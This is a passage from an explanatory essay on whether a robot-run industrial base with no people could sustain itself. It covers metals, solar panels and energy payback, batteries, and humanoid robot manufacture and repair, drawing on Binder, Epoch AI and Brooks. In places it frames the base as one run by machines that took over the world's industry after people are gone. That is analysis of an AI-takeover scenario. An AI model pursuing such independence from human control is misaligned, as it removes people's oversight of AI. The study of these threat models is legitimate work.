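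He leaves out copper because the Moon has so little, and lithium, chromium and manganese because they are too hard to extract at first. Some of these omissions do no harm there. For example, steel doesn't need chromium to prevent rust on the Moon, which has no air or water. On Earth, steel without chromium would need paint, zinc or some other protection.

Ellery leaves two problems for later work: the impurities that real minerals would leave in the metals, and the effect of omitting minor alloy ingredients. The nickel, cobalt, tungsten and selenium would have to come from the remains of iron asteroids buried in the Moon, and he concedes in his earlier paper that usable deposits may not lie near the surface.

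Giving up chips would reduce mining and refining the most. Ellery calls a modern chip factory "totally infeasible" as part of a self-copying system and instead uses vacuum tubes, which need only nickel, tungsten, an iron alloy and glass. His group has steered a small robot around obstacles with a circuit of two artificial neurons that could in principle be built from tubes. But at one watt per tube, replacing the 100 billion transistors in a single AI accelerator would take 100 gigawatts, about three times Britain's average electricity demand.

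The example base therefore can't use the whole list, but it could use the parts for frames, motors, wiring and insulation, and keep the rarer elements for the fab. It could also get reagents more easily than a lunar factory, because seawater contains all the sodium and chlorine it would need.

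## Energy: solar panels made with solar power

Every furnace, fab and server in the base stops without electricity. The example base's data centre draws a constant 150 MW, which machines that took over the world's industry could get from a single existing power station. A base meant to last indefinitely also has to build new power stations, and most people who write about closed industrial loops assume the new stations would be solar.

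### Inherited power stations

The table gives typical figures for a plant supplying 150 MW all year.

| Source | Fuel | Main parts that wear out | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro | None | Turbine runners, generator windings, gates | About 40 years for machinery, a century or more for the dam |
| Gas | 250 million cubic metres a year | Turbine blades, every three to six years | 25–40 years |
| Nuclear | 3–4 tons of enriched uranium a year | Pumps, valves, instruments, steam generators | 60–80 years |
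| New solar | None | Inverters, after about 15 years | 25–30 years |

If the base only had to survive, its best power source would be an existing dam. The Hoover Dam opened in 1936 and still generates roughly 400 MW on average. It runs at night, and robots could rewind its generators with copper wire and insulation. But drought and silt could reduce its output, and the base would have to move to the river or maintain a long power line.

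Gas plants need constant attention. Wells run dry, so the base would have to keep drilling new ones and maintain pipelines and compressors. Only a few firms can cast the turbine blades, which are single crystals of nickel alloy. The blades have cooling channels inside because they work in gas hotter than their melting point.

Nuclear fuel is much easier to store, since 20 years' supply would weigh about 70 tons. But most reactors produce around 1,000 MW, far more than the data centre needs, and they need cooling even after they shut down. To build a new one, the base would need a uranium enrichment plant and a forge that can shape a steel pressure vessel weighing hundreds of tons.

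Binder considered the same choice for a fast-growing economy in a later article in his series. He ruled out hydro and wind because there are too few good sites, fossil fuels because they are finite and emit carbon dioxide, and nuclear because large plants take too long to build. Solar also suits a small base. Panels have no moving parts, losing one reduces output by only a few hundred watts, and the factory that makes them can run on their power. But the base has to cover a lot of land with panels and store power for the night.

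### How many panels the example base needs

A solar panel's rated power is its output in strong midday sun. Its capacity factor is its average output as a share of that rating, and 20 per cent is reasonable for a sunny site. To average 150 MW, the data centre therefore needs 150 ÷ 0.2 = 750 MW of panels, not counting storage losses. If panels last 25 years, the base has to replace 30 MW of them a year.

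The capacity needed depends heavily on location. Stucki, Götz and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems*, a study for the International Energy Agency's solar programme (IEA PVPS), assume that a European roof yields 976 kWh a year per kilowatt of panels. At that capacity factor of 11 per cent, the base would need about 1,350 MW. They also assume that panels lose 0.7 per cent of their output each year. Output from a field with panels of every age up to 25 years would be down by almost 9 per cent on average, so the base should really install about 820 MW. A 40-year-old panel with intact seals would still give more than 70 per cent of its original power, and a base with spare land might leave it in place.

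Thirty megawatts a year is very little by industry standards. The *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, lists German panel factories with capacities from 50 to 1,200 MW a year. The largest could make the base's yearly supply in nine days. Factories worldwide produced about 703 GW in 2024, or 30 MW every 22 minutes. A factory designed by the architects Kiss + Cathcart and completed in 1984 made only one megawatt of thin-film panels a year.

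The earlier stages of panel production take place in larger plants and in fewer places. The base would need 76 tons of purified silicon a year for its panels, while the biggest new plants make around 100,000 tons a year. China makes about 80 per cent of panels and more than 95 per cent of the silicon ingots and wafers, according to Fraunhofer ISE. A base that inherited the world's equipment would have time to solve these problems, because by the end of 2024 people had installed nearly 2,900 times as many panels as it would need.

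### From quartz to panel

Nearly all solar panels use silicon. Factories refine it into polysilicon and grow that into a single crystal, as they do for chips, but the silicon can be less pure. Diamond-coated wires then saw the crystal into wafers about 0.16 mm thick, turning a quarter of the silicon into dust.

To turn a wafer into a solar cell, a furnace diffuses boron or phosphorus into one side. This creates an electric field that pushes electrons one way when light knocks them loose. Another machine adds a coating that reduces reflection, and a printer adds thin lines of silver paste to collect the current. A panel factory then connects the cells with copper ribbon, seals them in plastic behind a sheet of glass, and adds a frame and a junction box.

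Stucki and colleagues give the energy used at each step. The last column below converts their figures to energy per kilowatt of panels, which takes 2.54 kg of polysilicon and covers 4.8 square metres. The conversion assumes Fraunhofer ISE's ratio of 1.5 kg of crude silicon per kilogram of polysilicon.

| Step | Energy use | Electricity per kW of panels |
|---|---|---|
| Crude silicon | 12 kWh per kg | 46 kWh |
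| Polysilicon | 52 kWh per kg, plus 12 kWh of heat | 133 kWh |
| Crystal growing | 13.5 kWh per kg | 34 kWh |
| Sawing wafers | 2.7 kWh per m² | 13 kWh |
| Making cells | 9.7 kWh per m² | 46 kWh |
| Assembling panels | 3.6 kWh per m² | 17 kWh |
| Total | | About 290 kWh |

Purifying the silicon takes almost half of the electricity. At a capacity factor of 20 per cent, a kilowatt of panels generates about 1,750 kWh a year, so in 60 days it could generate as much electricity as all six steps use. For the example base, making 30 MW of panels a year would take an average of 1 MW of power.

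### Glass, frames, inverters and batteries

Silicon is less than 3 per cent of a finished panel's weight. Using Fraunhofer ISE's breakdown of a panel weighing 11.6 kg per square metre, the base's yearly replacements would contain:

| Material | Share of weight | Tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Glass | 67.5% | 1,120 |
| Aluminium frame | 12.7% | 210 |
| Plastic layers | 10.4% | 170 |
| Silicon | 2.7% | 45 |
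| Copper | 1.3% | 22 |
| Silver paste | 0.05% | 0.8 |

The base could do without some of these materials. Fraunhofer ISE lists copper and aluminium as substitutes for silver, and says aluminium frames can be replaced with steel or plastic ones or left out entirely. Glass has no good substitute if panels are to last for decades. A modern glass furnace makes 1,120 tons in about two days, but it has to stay hot for ten years or more because its brick lining cracks when it cools. A small base would need a much smaller furnace, like those used for speciality glass, even though it would be less efficient.

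Panels produce direct current at a voltage that changes with the sunlight. An inverter turns this into steady alternating current using power transistors that switch thousands of times a second, and a transformer raises the voltage for the power line. Stucki and colleagues assume that inverters last 15 years. At that rate, the base would replace 50 MW of inverters a year, more than its yearly 30 MW of panels. Each inverter contains transistors, capacitors and a control board, so the solar field and the chip fab depend on each other.

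Supplying power at night is the larger problem. If 60 per cent of the data centre's electricity has to pass through storage, the batteries must deliver about 2,160 MWh a day. Lithium batteries that return 90 per cent of the energy put into them would raise the panels needed from 750 MW to 800 MW. If they lasted 15 years, the base would have to make 144 MWh of them a year. Iron-air batteries store energy by turning rust into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again. They use cheaper materials but return only about 55 per cent of the energy, which would raise the panels needed to about 1,120 MW.

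That covers one ordinary night. Getting through three dark days would take five times the storage. The base could need fewer batteries if it ran fewer accelerators in bad weather or kept an inherited dam as a reserve.

### Energy payback time and the limit on growth

Energy payback time is the time an energy system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. It limits how fast a solar-powered economy can grow. Suppose a solar field produces an average of 100 MW and has a payback time of *T* years. If the base uses all of that output to build more panels, it adds 100 ÷ *T* MW of average output each year. The growth rate is therefore at most 1 ÷ *T* per year, and the field takes at least 0.69 × *T* years to double. With a payback time of one year, the minimum is a little over eight months.

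A working base has other uses for its power, and its panels wear out. If it spends a share *f* of its output on energy equipment that lasts *L* years, then:

growth rate = *f* ÷ *T* − 1 ÷ *L*

The field stays the same size when *f* equals *T* ÷ *L*. With a payback time of one year and a life of 25 years, that is 4 per cent of its output. Payback time is therefore a mild limit on a base meant to stay the same size, though it severely limits one meant to double every few months.

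Current estimates of energy payback time are all close to one year. Stucki and colleagues calculate 1.0 year for a European rooftop system with ordinary silicon panels. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* gives 1.1 years in northern Europe and 0.9 in the south, and its July edition (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) also gives about a year. Payback time has fallen by about 13 per cent with each doubling of the number of panels ever made. At that pace, halving it would take five more doublings.

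These figures need adjusting for a closed base because they count primary energy, which is the energy in the fuel that a power station burns. Fraunhofer ISE assumes that the grid turns 35 per cent of its fuel into electricity, so it counts each kilowatt-hour from a panel as saving 2.9 kWh of fuel. A base without fossil fuels has no such fuel to save. The electricity used to make the panels was multiplied by the same factor, so that part of the payback time stays the same. But the gas and coal that factories burn for heat were not, and the base has to replace each kilowatt-hour of that heat with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A published payback of one year could therefore mean anything from one to 2.9 years in an all-electric base.

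The same convention distorts comparisons between countries. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports Fraunhofer ISE estimates of payback time ranging from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada. Sunshine explains part of the gap, but the calculated payback is also shorter where the local grid wastes more fuel.

The rooftop system that Stucki and colleagues studied also has no storage. It consists of panels, cabling, mountings and an inverter, and a grid supplies power after dark. An isolated base would have to add batteries and extra panels to charge them.

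### Power for the rest of the base

The data centre may use only a small share of the electricity. The next table uses the rough guesses from the discussion of scrap metal: a million tons of steel, 100,000 tons of aluminium and 50,000 tons of copper a year. It also assumes 100,000 robots and vehicles averaging half a kilowatt each, and a fab that draws 30 MW even when nearly idle because its air filters and vacuum pumps never stop.

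| Load | Average power with metal from scrap (MW) | With metal from ore (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 150 | 150 |
| Chip fab | 30 | 30 |
| Steel | 70 | 460 |
| Aluminium | 10 | 230 |
| Copper | 10 | 60 |
| Robots and vehicles | 50 | 50 |
| Replacing the solar equipment | 20 | 70 |
| Total | 340 | 1,050 |
| Panels needed, before storage losses | 1,700 | 5,250 |
| Panels replaced each year | 68 | 210 |

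Every figure outside the first row could be several times too high or too low, but the difference between the columns is robust. Melting scrap takes far less energy than extracting metal from ore, so access to scrapyards could cut the solar field the base needs by two-thirds. Even the larger field would need only about a sixth of the output of the biggest German panel factory. Some of these loads don't need power at night. A scrap furnace can run by day and sit idle overnight, but an aluminium smelter can't, because its molten bath freezes within hours of losing power.

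### The solar breeder

Solarex tried a small version of this loop in the early 1980s. Two former satellite engineers, Joseph Lindmayer and Peter Varadi, had founded the company in 1973 to make solar panels for use on Earth. Its new factory in Frederick, Maryland, had a sloping roof covered in the company's own panels. People called the factory a "solar breeder", after the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it burns.

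The roof had a peak power of 200 kW, according to Energy Central's *Solar Re-onshoring*. A picture caption in CleanTechnica's *A Review of Sun Above the Horizon*, taken from Varadi's book, describes it as the world's first rooftop solar system and the largest of its time. The caption gives its size as 200 MW, which must be a mistake, since that many panels would have covered more than a square kilometre.

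In Maryland's climate, 200 kW of panels would generate about 250 MWh a year, or an average of less than 30 kW. One modern crystal-growing machine draws more than that, so the roof can't have powered the whole factory for long. At the energy use in the table above, a year's output would be enough to make about 860 kW of panels from quartz. But panels used far more silicon then. Even in 2004 they took about 16 grams per watt, eight times as much as now. At that rate, a year's output would have been enough to make the silicon crystals for less than 200 kW of panels, roughly enough to replace those on the roof.

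The factory did make many panels for sale. By the early 1980s Solarex was the largest maker of panels for use on the ground, with more than 600 employees and factories on four continents, according to an obituary, *Peter F. Varadi* (2022). The oil company Amoco bought it in 1983. The breeder showed that a panel factory could use its own panels, but other firms supplied its glass, metal and machines, and people did the work.

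### Binder's disposable solar system

Binder calculated how long each American industry takes to produce enough to replace its own equipment, including everything its suppliers use. The calculation used the same tables and robot workers as before and left out whatever only people need. In an economy that had replaced fossil fuels with solar electricity, power generation took 1.57 years. Machine tools took 0.08 years, iron and steel 0.05, and computing 0.03.

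Solar power would therefore be the slowest sector by a wide margin, and would cap growth at 0.64 a year. Binder's rate for the whole economy falls from 1.15 a year with today's energy sources to 0.48 with solar, before he counts construction delays. The figure for fossil power stations was only 0.08 years because their energy arrives in the fuel, while a solar field has to be complete before it produces anything.

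He then asked how short the payback time could be if engineers designed panels to minimize it. Most of a panel's weight is there to protect it for decades, so he designed one to last only a year.

- The panel is a plastic film weighing 100 grams per square metre, less than a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary panel. Robots unroll it on the ground and staple it down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly, each half a micrometre thick.
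- Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare, and aluminium lines on steel towers carry it onwards at 500,000 volts.
- Iron-air batteries, filled with ordinary iron ore, supply power at night.

Binder added up the energy needed to make each material, per watt of average output. For a system with storage and a 1,000 km power line, the total is 0.9 megajoules per watt, which the system generates in about ten days (900,000 seconds). Nearly two-thirds of the energy goes into making the cables, converters and power line, and about a sixth into making the panel.

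The factories need energy too. If an economy grows quickly, most of its machines are new, and the energy in each one has to be charged to the little it has made so far. Binder gives every process a breakeven time, the time a machine must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. For an aluminium smelting cell, this is 16 days. Counting the factories, the payback time becomes:

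payback = *T* + *g* × *S*

*T* is the 10.4 days calculated above, and *g* is the growth rate. *S* is the sum, over all 36 processes, of each one's share of *T* multiplied by its breakeven time, which comes to 154 day². Since *g* can't exceed 1 ÷ payback, it is at most about 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to process materials and build the plants raises the doubling time to 16 days.

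| Design | Payback without factories (days) | Shortest doubling time with factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 | 23 |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 | 16 |

Batteries speed up the long-distance design because they keep the current steady. A line that carries power only by day needs about 2.5 times as much metal to deliver the same energy with the same losses.

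The result depends much more on parts that nobody has proved in the field than on new kinds of factory. With equipment as heavy as today's, Binder still gets a doubling time of 32 days. But perovskite panels of this kind are not in large-scale production, and moisture destroys the material. The battery's catalyst has run for hundreds of hours, while the design needs it to last 8,760. Binder developed the system with the AI model Claude, which also estimated each factory's weight and construction time. At 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present power use, the panels would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine, although seawater contains more iodine and other recipes might avoid caesium.

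Binder presents these times as limits set by energy alone. He expects chips, robots and vehicles to be harder to copy quickly because their supply chains are longer. So even if the solar field could double in 16 days, the economy as a whole might grow much more slowly.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites Binder's design as the only public example its writers could think of in which someone worked out a future technology in detail while assuming abundant AI labour. To answer the complaint that such exercises never work, it points to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. It admits to picking successes, and a list of the failures might look much worse. Tsiolkovsky's case also supports reading Binder's design only as evidence of what is possible, because his equation correctly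 showed that spaceflight was possible but didn't predict how long the pumps and nozzles would take to develop.

For a base of fixed size, replacing a whole system of disposable panels every year would take about 3 per cent of the system's output (10.4 days out of 365), compared with 6 per cent for ordinary equipment with a payback of 1.57 years and a life of 25. The example base would need about 370 tons of film a year instead of 1,700 tons of ordinary panels. But robots would have to lay nearly four square kilometres of film every year, and the base would be vulnerable to long stoppages. If its panel factory broke down for six months, half of the film would wear out before production restarted, compared with about 2 per cent of a field of ordinary panels.

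## Robots that make and repair robots

In a base without people, machines have to do the work of fitters, drivers and repair crews, and other machines have to replace those that wear out. Several companies say their robots already build robots. Those robots do part of the final assembly, using parts from other factories, which is only the first phase of Freitas and Gilbreath's programme. In a closed base, machines must also make every gear, motor, battery and chip.

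### The parts of a humanoid

A humanoid robot needs a motor at each major joint. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque (turning force), so the joint also has a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades speed for torque. In a strain wave reducer, a flexible steel cup with, say, 200 teeth sits inside a rigid ring with 202. An oval plug inside the cup presses the cup's teeth into the ring's at two opposite points. Each time the motor turns the plug once, the cup moves back by two teeth, so the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint.

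| Part | How factories make it | Main machines |
|---|---|---|
| Reducers | Cut steel gears, harden them, grind the teeth to within micrometres | Lathes, gear cutters, furnaces, grinders |
| Motors | Stamp thin steel sheets, wind copper wire, glue in magnets | Presses, winding machines |
| Bearings | Turn and grind steel rings, press balls from wire and polish them | Lathes, presses, furnaces, grinders |
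| Encoders, which measure a joint's angle | Print fine lines on a disc or magnetise a ring, then add a sensor chip | Lithography or magnetising equipment |
| Batteries | Coat metal foil with powders, roll it up, add electrolyte, charge it | Coaters, roller presses, winders, dry rooms |
| Chips | Pattern silicon wafers, then package the chips and solder them to boards | Chip fab, placement machines, ovens |
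| Frame and covers | Cast, mould, stamp or cut | Casting and moulding machines, presses, mills |

Most of these machines are ordinary engineering equipment that the base would need anyway for its pumps and trucks. The exceptions are the lithography equipment and the plants that refine rare earths for magnets.

The number of robots the base needs affects which machines it should use to make their parts. The estimate of the base's electricity use allowed for 100,000 robots and vehicles. If all of them were humanoids that worked 8,000 hours a year and lasted 20,000 hours, the base would have to make 40,000 replacements a year. According to *BotQ*, the American company Figure's description of its humanoid factory, the Figure 02 prototype relied on computer-controlled machining, which cuts each part from solid metal. For the Figure 03, the company switched to casting, moulding and stamping, and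 parts that had spent over a week on a machine now take less than 20 seconds. At 40,000 robots a year, a part that took a week to cut would keep about 770 machines busy all year, while a part that took 20 seconds to mould would need one machine for about nine days. But each type of moulded part needs its own steel mould, so a base with only a few hundred robots might do better to cut its parts from solid metal.

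### How many robots the world can make

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many robots of five types the world made in 2025 and how fast output had been doubling since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

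The number of humanoid robots depends heavily on what counts as one. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the Chinese company UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but only 921 of them were full-size. The total matches Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world in 2025.

Epoch AI also calculated how many robots the current supply of parts would allow, by dividing the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one robot. For example, factories make about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year and a humanoid needs six, so that output could supply 500,000 humanoids a year.

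| Part | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | – |
| Lead screws, ball screws | 2.5 million each | – |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.5 million |
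| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

Reducers therefore limit humanoid output to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 figure. Supplies of cameras, batteries, wiring and ordinary bearings would allow far higher output. These limits assume that every part goes to humanoids, which is unrealistic while other industries also buy the parts. The assumption is more realistic for an industrial base without people, because many of the other buyers would be gone, but industrial arms and machine tools would still need some of the reducers.

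The example base would need 40,000 humanoids a year, or 8 per cent of that ceiling. A much larger base would come close to it. Cotra spoke of millions of robot bodies, and each million would need 400,000 replacements a year if the robots lasted as long as those in the example.

Robots with more complex hands need more reducers, so current reducer output would supply fewer of them. The typical robot in Epoch AI's analysis has about 22 reducers and fairly simple hands, whereas Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand. Epoch AI thinks such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave reducers, current output would supply only about 200,000 humanoids. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, and existing factories may not be able to make enough of them.

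Reducer production should be easier to expand than chip production, since it needs no cleanrooms and its tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres. Epoch AI expects output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and thinks a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

Epoch AI assumes that a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China, where Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight. Elsewhere it would usually take two years or more, though converting a car plant could take six to ten months. Epoch AI bases its estimate of floor space on RoboFab, a factory owned by the American company Agility. RoboFab covers about 6,500 square metres and makes perhaps 150 to 500 humanoids a year, with a target of 10,000. Epoch AI assumes that it will reach 60 per cent of the target, or about one robot per square metre a year.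 At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 10 square kilometres of factory floor, 20 times as much as Tesla's Texas factory has.

Epoch AI estimates that building those factories would take 40,000 construction workers, and that running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people. The staffing figures come from battery and car factories. RoboFab plans to have 500 staff, and with the same number of staff per square metre, the factories would need nearly 800,000. Epoch AI expects larger factories to need fewer people for their size.

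Epoch AI combines these limits to estimate how many humanoids could be made a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. It considers 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. Going above 15 million would need unusual luck. A separate method, based on how quickly countries expanded wartime production of tanks, aircraft and drones, gives 10 to 30 million. Epoch AI prefers the lower figures because they allow for the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of reducers.

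Epoch AI assumes throughout that people run the factories. It mostly sets aside robots building robots, which it thinks would speed up production only after the first few waves. Its part ceilings count the reducers needed for new robots but not those needed for repairs.

### Factories where robots build robots

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial arms and machine-tool controllers, has automated much of its own production. FANUC says robots do every step from mounting the circuit boards to testing at its factories for servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive a robot's motors. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes its sheet-metal plant, opened in 2000, where robots cut, bend, weld and paint the cabinets for robot controllers. The company also machines, presses and die-casts parts itself, and reports long hours of unattended machining. The International Federation of Robotics'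 *fanuc produces 750000th robot* put FANUC's output at about 8,000 robots a month.

*Global Automation Leader Fanuc Announces Production of 750,000th Robot*, a supplier's announcement in Packaging World, calls FANUC's factories "fully automated", but people still work in them. FANUC itself describes robots assembling machine-tool spindles alongside human workers. Industrial Automation India reports that several FANUC lines can run unattended for weeks, while people do the design, programming, preventive maintenance and supervision. An industrial base without people would have to automate the maintenance as well.

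ABB, a Swiss-Swedish company, opened a factory in Shanghai in 2022 where robots help build new robots by driving screws and handling materials. People work beside them on other tasks.

The largest recent example from a humanoid maker is UBTECH's factory in Liuzhou, southern China, which began production on 12 September 2026. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) gives its capacity as 10,000 robots a year, or one every 10 minutes. Those figures imply that the line runs for about 1,700 hours a year, roughly a single daytime shift. Running around the clock, it could in principle make over 50,000 robots a year, more than the example base needs. But MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) notes that the factory has not yet shown that it can sustain its planned capacity over a long period.

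UBTECH's wheeled Cruzr robots unstack deliveries, load parts and carry them between stations. The Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* lists the final-assembly equipment as robotic arms, driverless vehicles, lifting aids and rotating worktables. Each robot contains more than 2,000 screws of about 50 types, and special stations control how deep and tight each screw goes, according to Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm*. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* reports that specialised machines and human workers still do much of the precise assembly. UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its own robots do unaided, MixNews reports.

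Lee expects fixed machines to do most of a job while people bring them the parts. The division of labour at Liuzhou partly reverses this, because mobile robots have taken over some of the carrying while people still do the more precise work.

Figure made a similar plan for BotQ in 2025. It had already automated jobs such as greasing gearboxes and testing battery cells, and it intended its humanoids to carry materials and assemble key parts under human oversight. In April 2026 the company said output had risen from one robot a day to one an hour and it had delivered more than 350 robots, according to El Español's *Estados Unidos marca las normas* (2026). At one an hour around the clock, BotQ would make about 8,800 robots a year, fewer than the 12,000 Figure gives as its capacity.

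Assembly is probably a small part of the total work. If RoboFab's 500 staff each worked 2,000 hours a year and made 10,000 robots, each robot would take 100 hours. It would take only 8 to 24 hours at the staffing levels Epoch AI gives for very large factories. The rest of the labour goes into parts and materials, and neither Figure nor UBTECH makes all of its own. Figure assembles its own actuators, hands and batteries but buys many of the pieces, in more than three dozen categories, from outside firms. According to NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes*, UBTECH vice-president Pang Jianxin said that mass-producing complex components without China's supply chain would be extremely difficult unless the company gave up its cost advantage.

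The machines that make those components don't need to look like people. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that machines can make more machines without large numbers of robots building robots. A gear grinder with an automatic loader does more for reducer production than a humanoid could. General-purpose robots are useful mainly for the work between such machines and for repairing them.

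### When a robot repays the work of building it

A fleet of robots can sustain itself only if the average robot does more work than it costs:

working hours over its life > hours to build it + hours to power it + hours to repair it

The hours needed to build a robot must include all the work upstream, from the mine to the chip fab. Nobody has counted them for a real robot, but dividing its price by an hourly wage gives a rough figure. At $30 an hour, a $30,000 robot takes about 1,000 hours of labour to build. If it works for 20,000 hours at a person's pace, it does 20 times as much work as went into building it. Electricity hardly changes this ratio, because a robot that draws half a kilowatt would use 10,000 kWh over its life, which at 10 cents per kWh costs as much as 33 hours of labour.

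Binder does the same calculation in money. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a single $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks, so it must last at least that long to break even. If such robots failed for good after one week, or 168 hours, each generation could supply only a sixth of the labour needed to build the next, and the fleet would soon disappear unless other machines did most of that work.

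The wage matters because many robot parts come from countries where people earn less, so a dollar buys more hours of their work. The next table shows how many hours a $30,000 robot with a 20,000-hour life returns for each hour used. Repair hours include the work of making spare parts.

| Hourly wage | Hours to build | No repairs | Repairs equal to 10% of working hours | Repairs equal to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
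| $60 | 500 | 40 | 8 | 1.9 |
| $30 | 1,000 | 20 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| $15 | 2,000 | 10 | 5 | 1.7 |
| $6 | 5,000 | 4 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

A long-lived robot passes the test at every wage in the table, but repairs can soon take more labour than building it did. At $30 an hour, repairs equal to 10 per cent of its working hours take twice as much labour as building it. If repairs take as many hours as the robot works, it never breaks even, however little labour it took to build. Slow work also reduces the return. Before any repairs, a robot that works at a quarter of a person's pace returns five times the labour used to build it, instead of 20 times.

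The margin has to be large because the fleet must run the mines, the fab and the power supply as well as make and repair its own robots.

### Breakdowns

Lee doubts that a robot would be worth using if it had to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow had worn out. This is less serious than a permanent failure. At $30 an hour, a week of continuous work is worth about $5,000, so the robot still produces a surplus if the new motor, transport and labour cost less than that in total.

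A robot can need frequent repairs even if its joints are durable. Suppose each of its 22 joints lasts 20,000 hours on average and they fail at random. One then fails about every 900 hours, or every five to six weeks of continuous work. If a new joint takes 25 hours to make and five to fit and test, these repairs take only about 3 per cent of the robot's working time, but over its life they reduce its return from 20 to about 12.

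For the example base's 100,000 robots, that would be about 2,400 failed joints a day, compared with 55 failed accelerators. The base would use as many reducers for repairs as for new robots, which would halve the number of robots Epoch AI's ceiling could support. A base could reduce its need for new joints by salvaging them from scrapped robots or using simpler machines with fewer joints.

Lee conceded that if AI systems needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, they could use ones that broke down weekly and constantly repair or replace them. Repair could work under the conditions described above. Replacement would require 52,000 robots a year, and each would take far more labour to build than it did before breaking down, so other machines would have to do most of the work. Lee's main point was that a whole civilisation needs far more than a thousand bodies, spread over many places. A robot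 that breaks down at a remote mine in Chile needs another robot and a stock of parts nearby.

There is little public evidence on how often humanoids fail in regular use. Figure 02 helped build more than 30,000 cars at BMW's plant in South Carolina over ten months of 2025, placing metal parts for welding, according to MixNews. UBTECH's Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes but depends on others for repairs. Kiến Thức reports that UBTECH has not fully published its robots' uptime, maintenance costs or need for human help, and that a research system it built for unloading goods succeeded 75 per cent of the time in the laboratory.

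### Touch, control and redesigned tools

Repair is less repetitive than assembly, so it requires more dexterity from a robot. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoids lack the sense of touch this work requires. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. He cites an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

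Figure and Tesla hope to teach robots manual skills by training them on large numbers of videos of people using their hands. Brooks doubts that this will work. He argues that computers learned to recognise speech and images partly because engineers had already spent decades finding out how to record and transmit sounds and pictures without losing what people need from them. No comparable technology exists for touch, which video doesn't capture. In another common method, people steer a robot through a task hundreds of times, but they usually can't feel what it is touching. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson guesses that robots trained this way are accurate to between 1 and 3 cm, which is enough to fold a towel but far too imprecise to fit a bearing.

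Brooks says that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, and that factories still mostly use two-jaw grippers and suction cups. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

Binder replies that hardware isn't what holds robots back. People began using remote manipulators to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. In each case a crude hand did skilled work because a person controlled it, which supports Cotra's view that robots mainly lack good control. Epoch AI adds that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

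The examples are good evidence that crude hands can do many jobs, but not that they can do them quickly or that an AI system could learn to control them as well as the human operators, who had spent their lives learning by touch how objects behave. In the match experiment, the woman was much slower without feeling in her fingertips, which supports Brooks's argument, but she did light the match. If a base's robots were slowed by the same amount, they could still do more work than it took to build them.

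Redesigning the work would make hands less important. Binder suggests mounting a drill on the robot's arm, so that the robot doesn't have to hold it and pull the trigger. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if someone gave machines "bigger knobs or something". Brooks expects many robots called humanoids in 15 years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's models. He warns people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot because of the energy in its legs when it falls. In a base without people, a falling robot would endanger only equipment and other robots.

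A base could design its own robots so that a damaged joint came off with a few large bolts and one plug. Easy repair can conflict with fast production. Figure combines small parts into larger ones to save assembly time, which may mean throwing away a whole part when one corner breaks. Inherited equipment is harder for robots to service because engineers designed its panels, cables and fasteners for human hands. A base that took over existing fabs and power stations would therefore need its most dexterous robots at the start, before it had built equipment suited to robots.

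## Machine tools and seed factories

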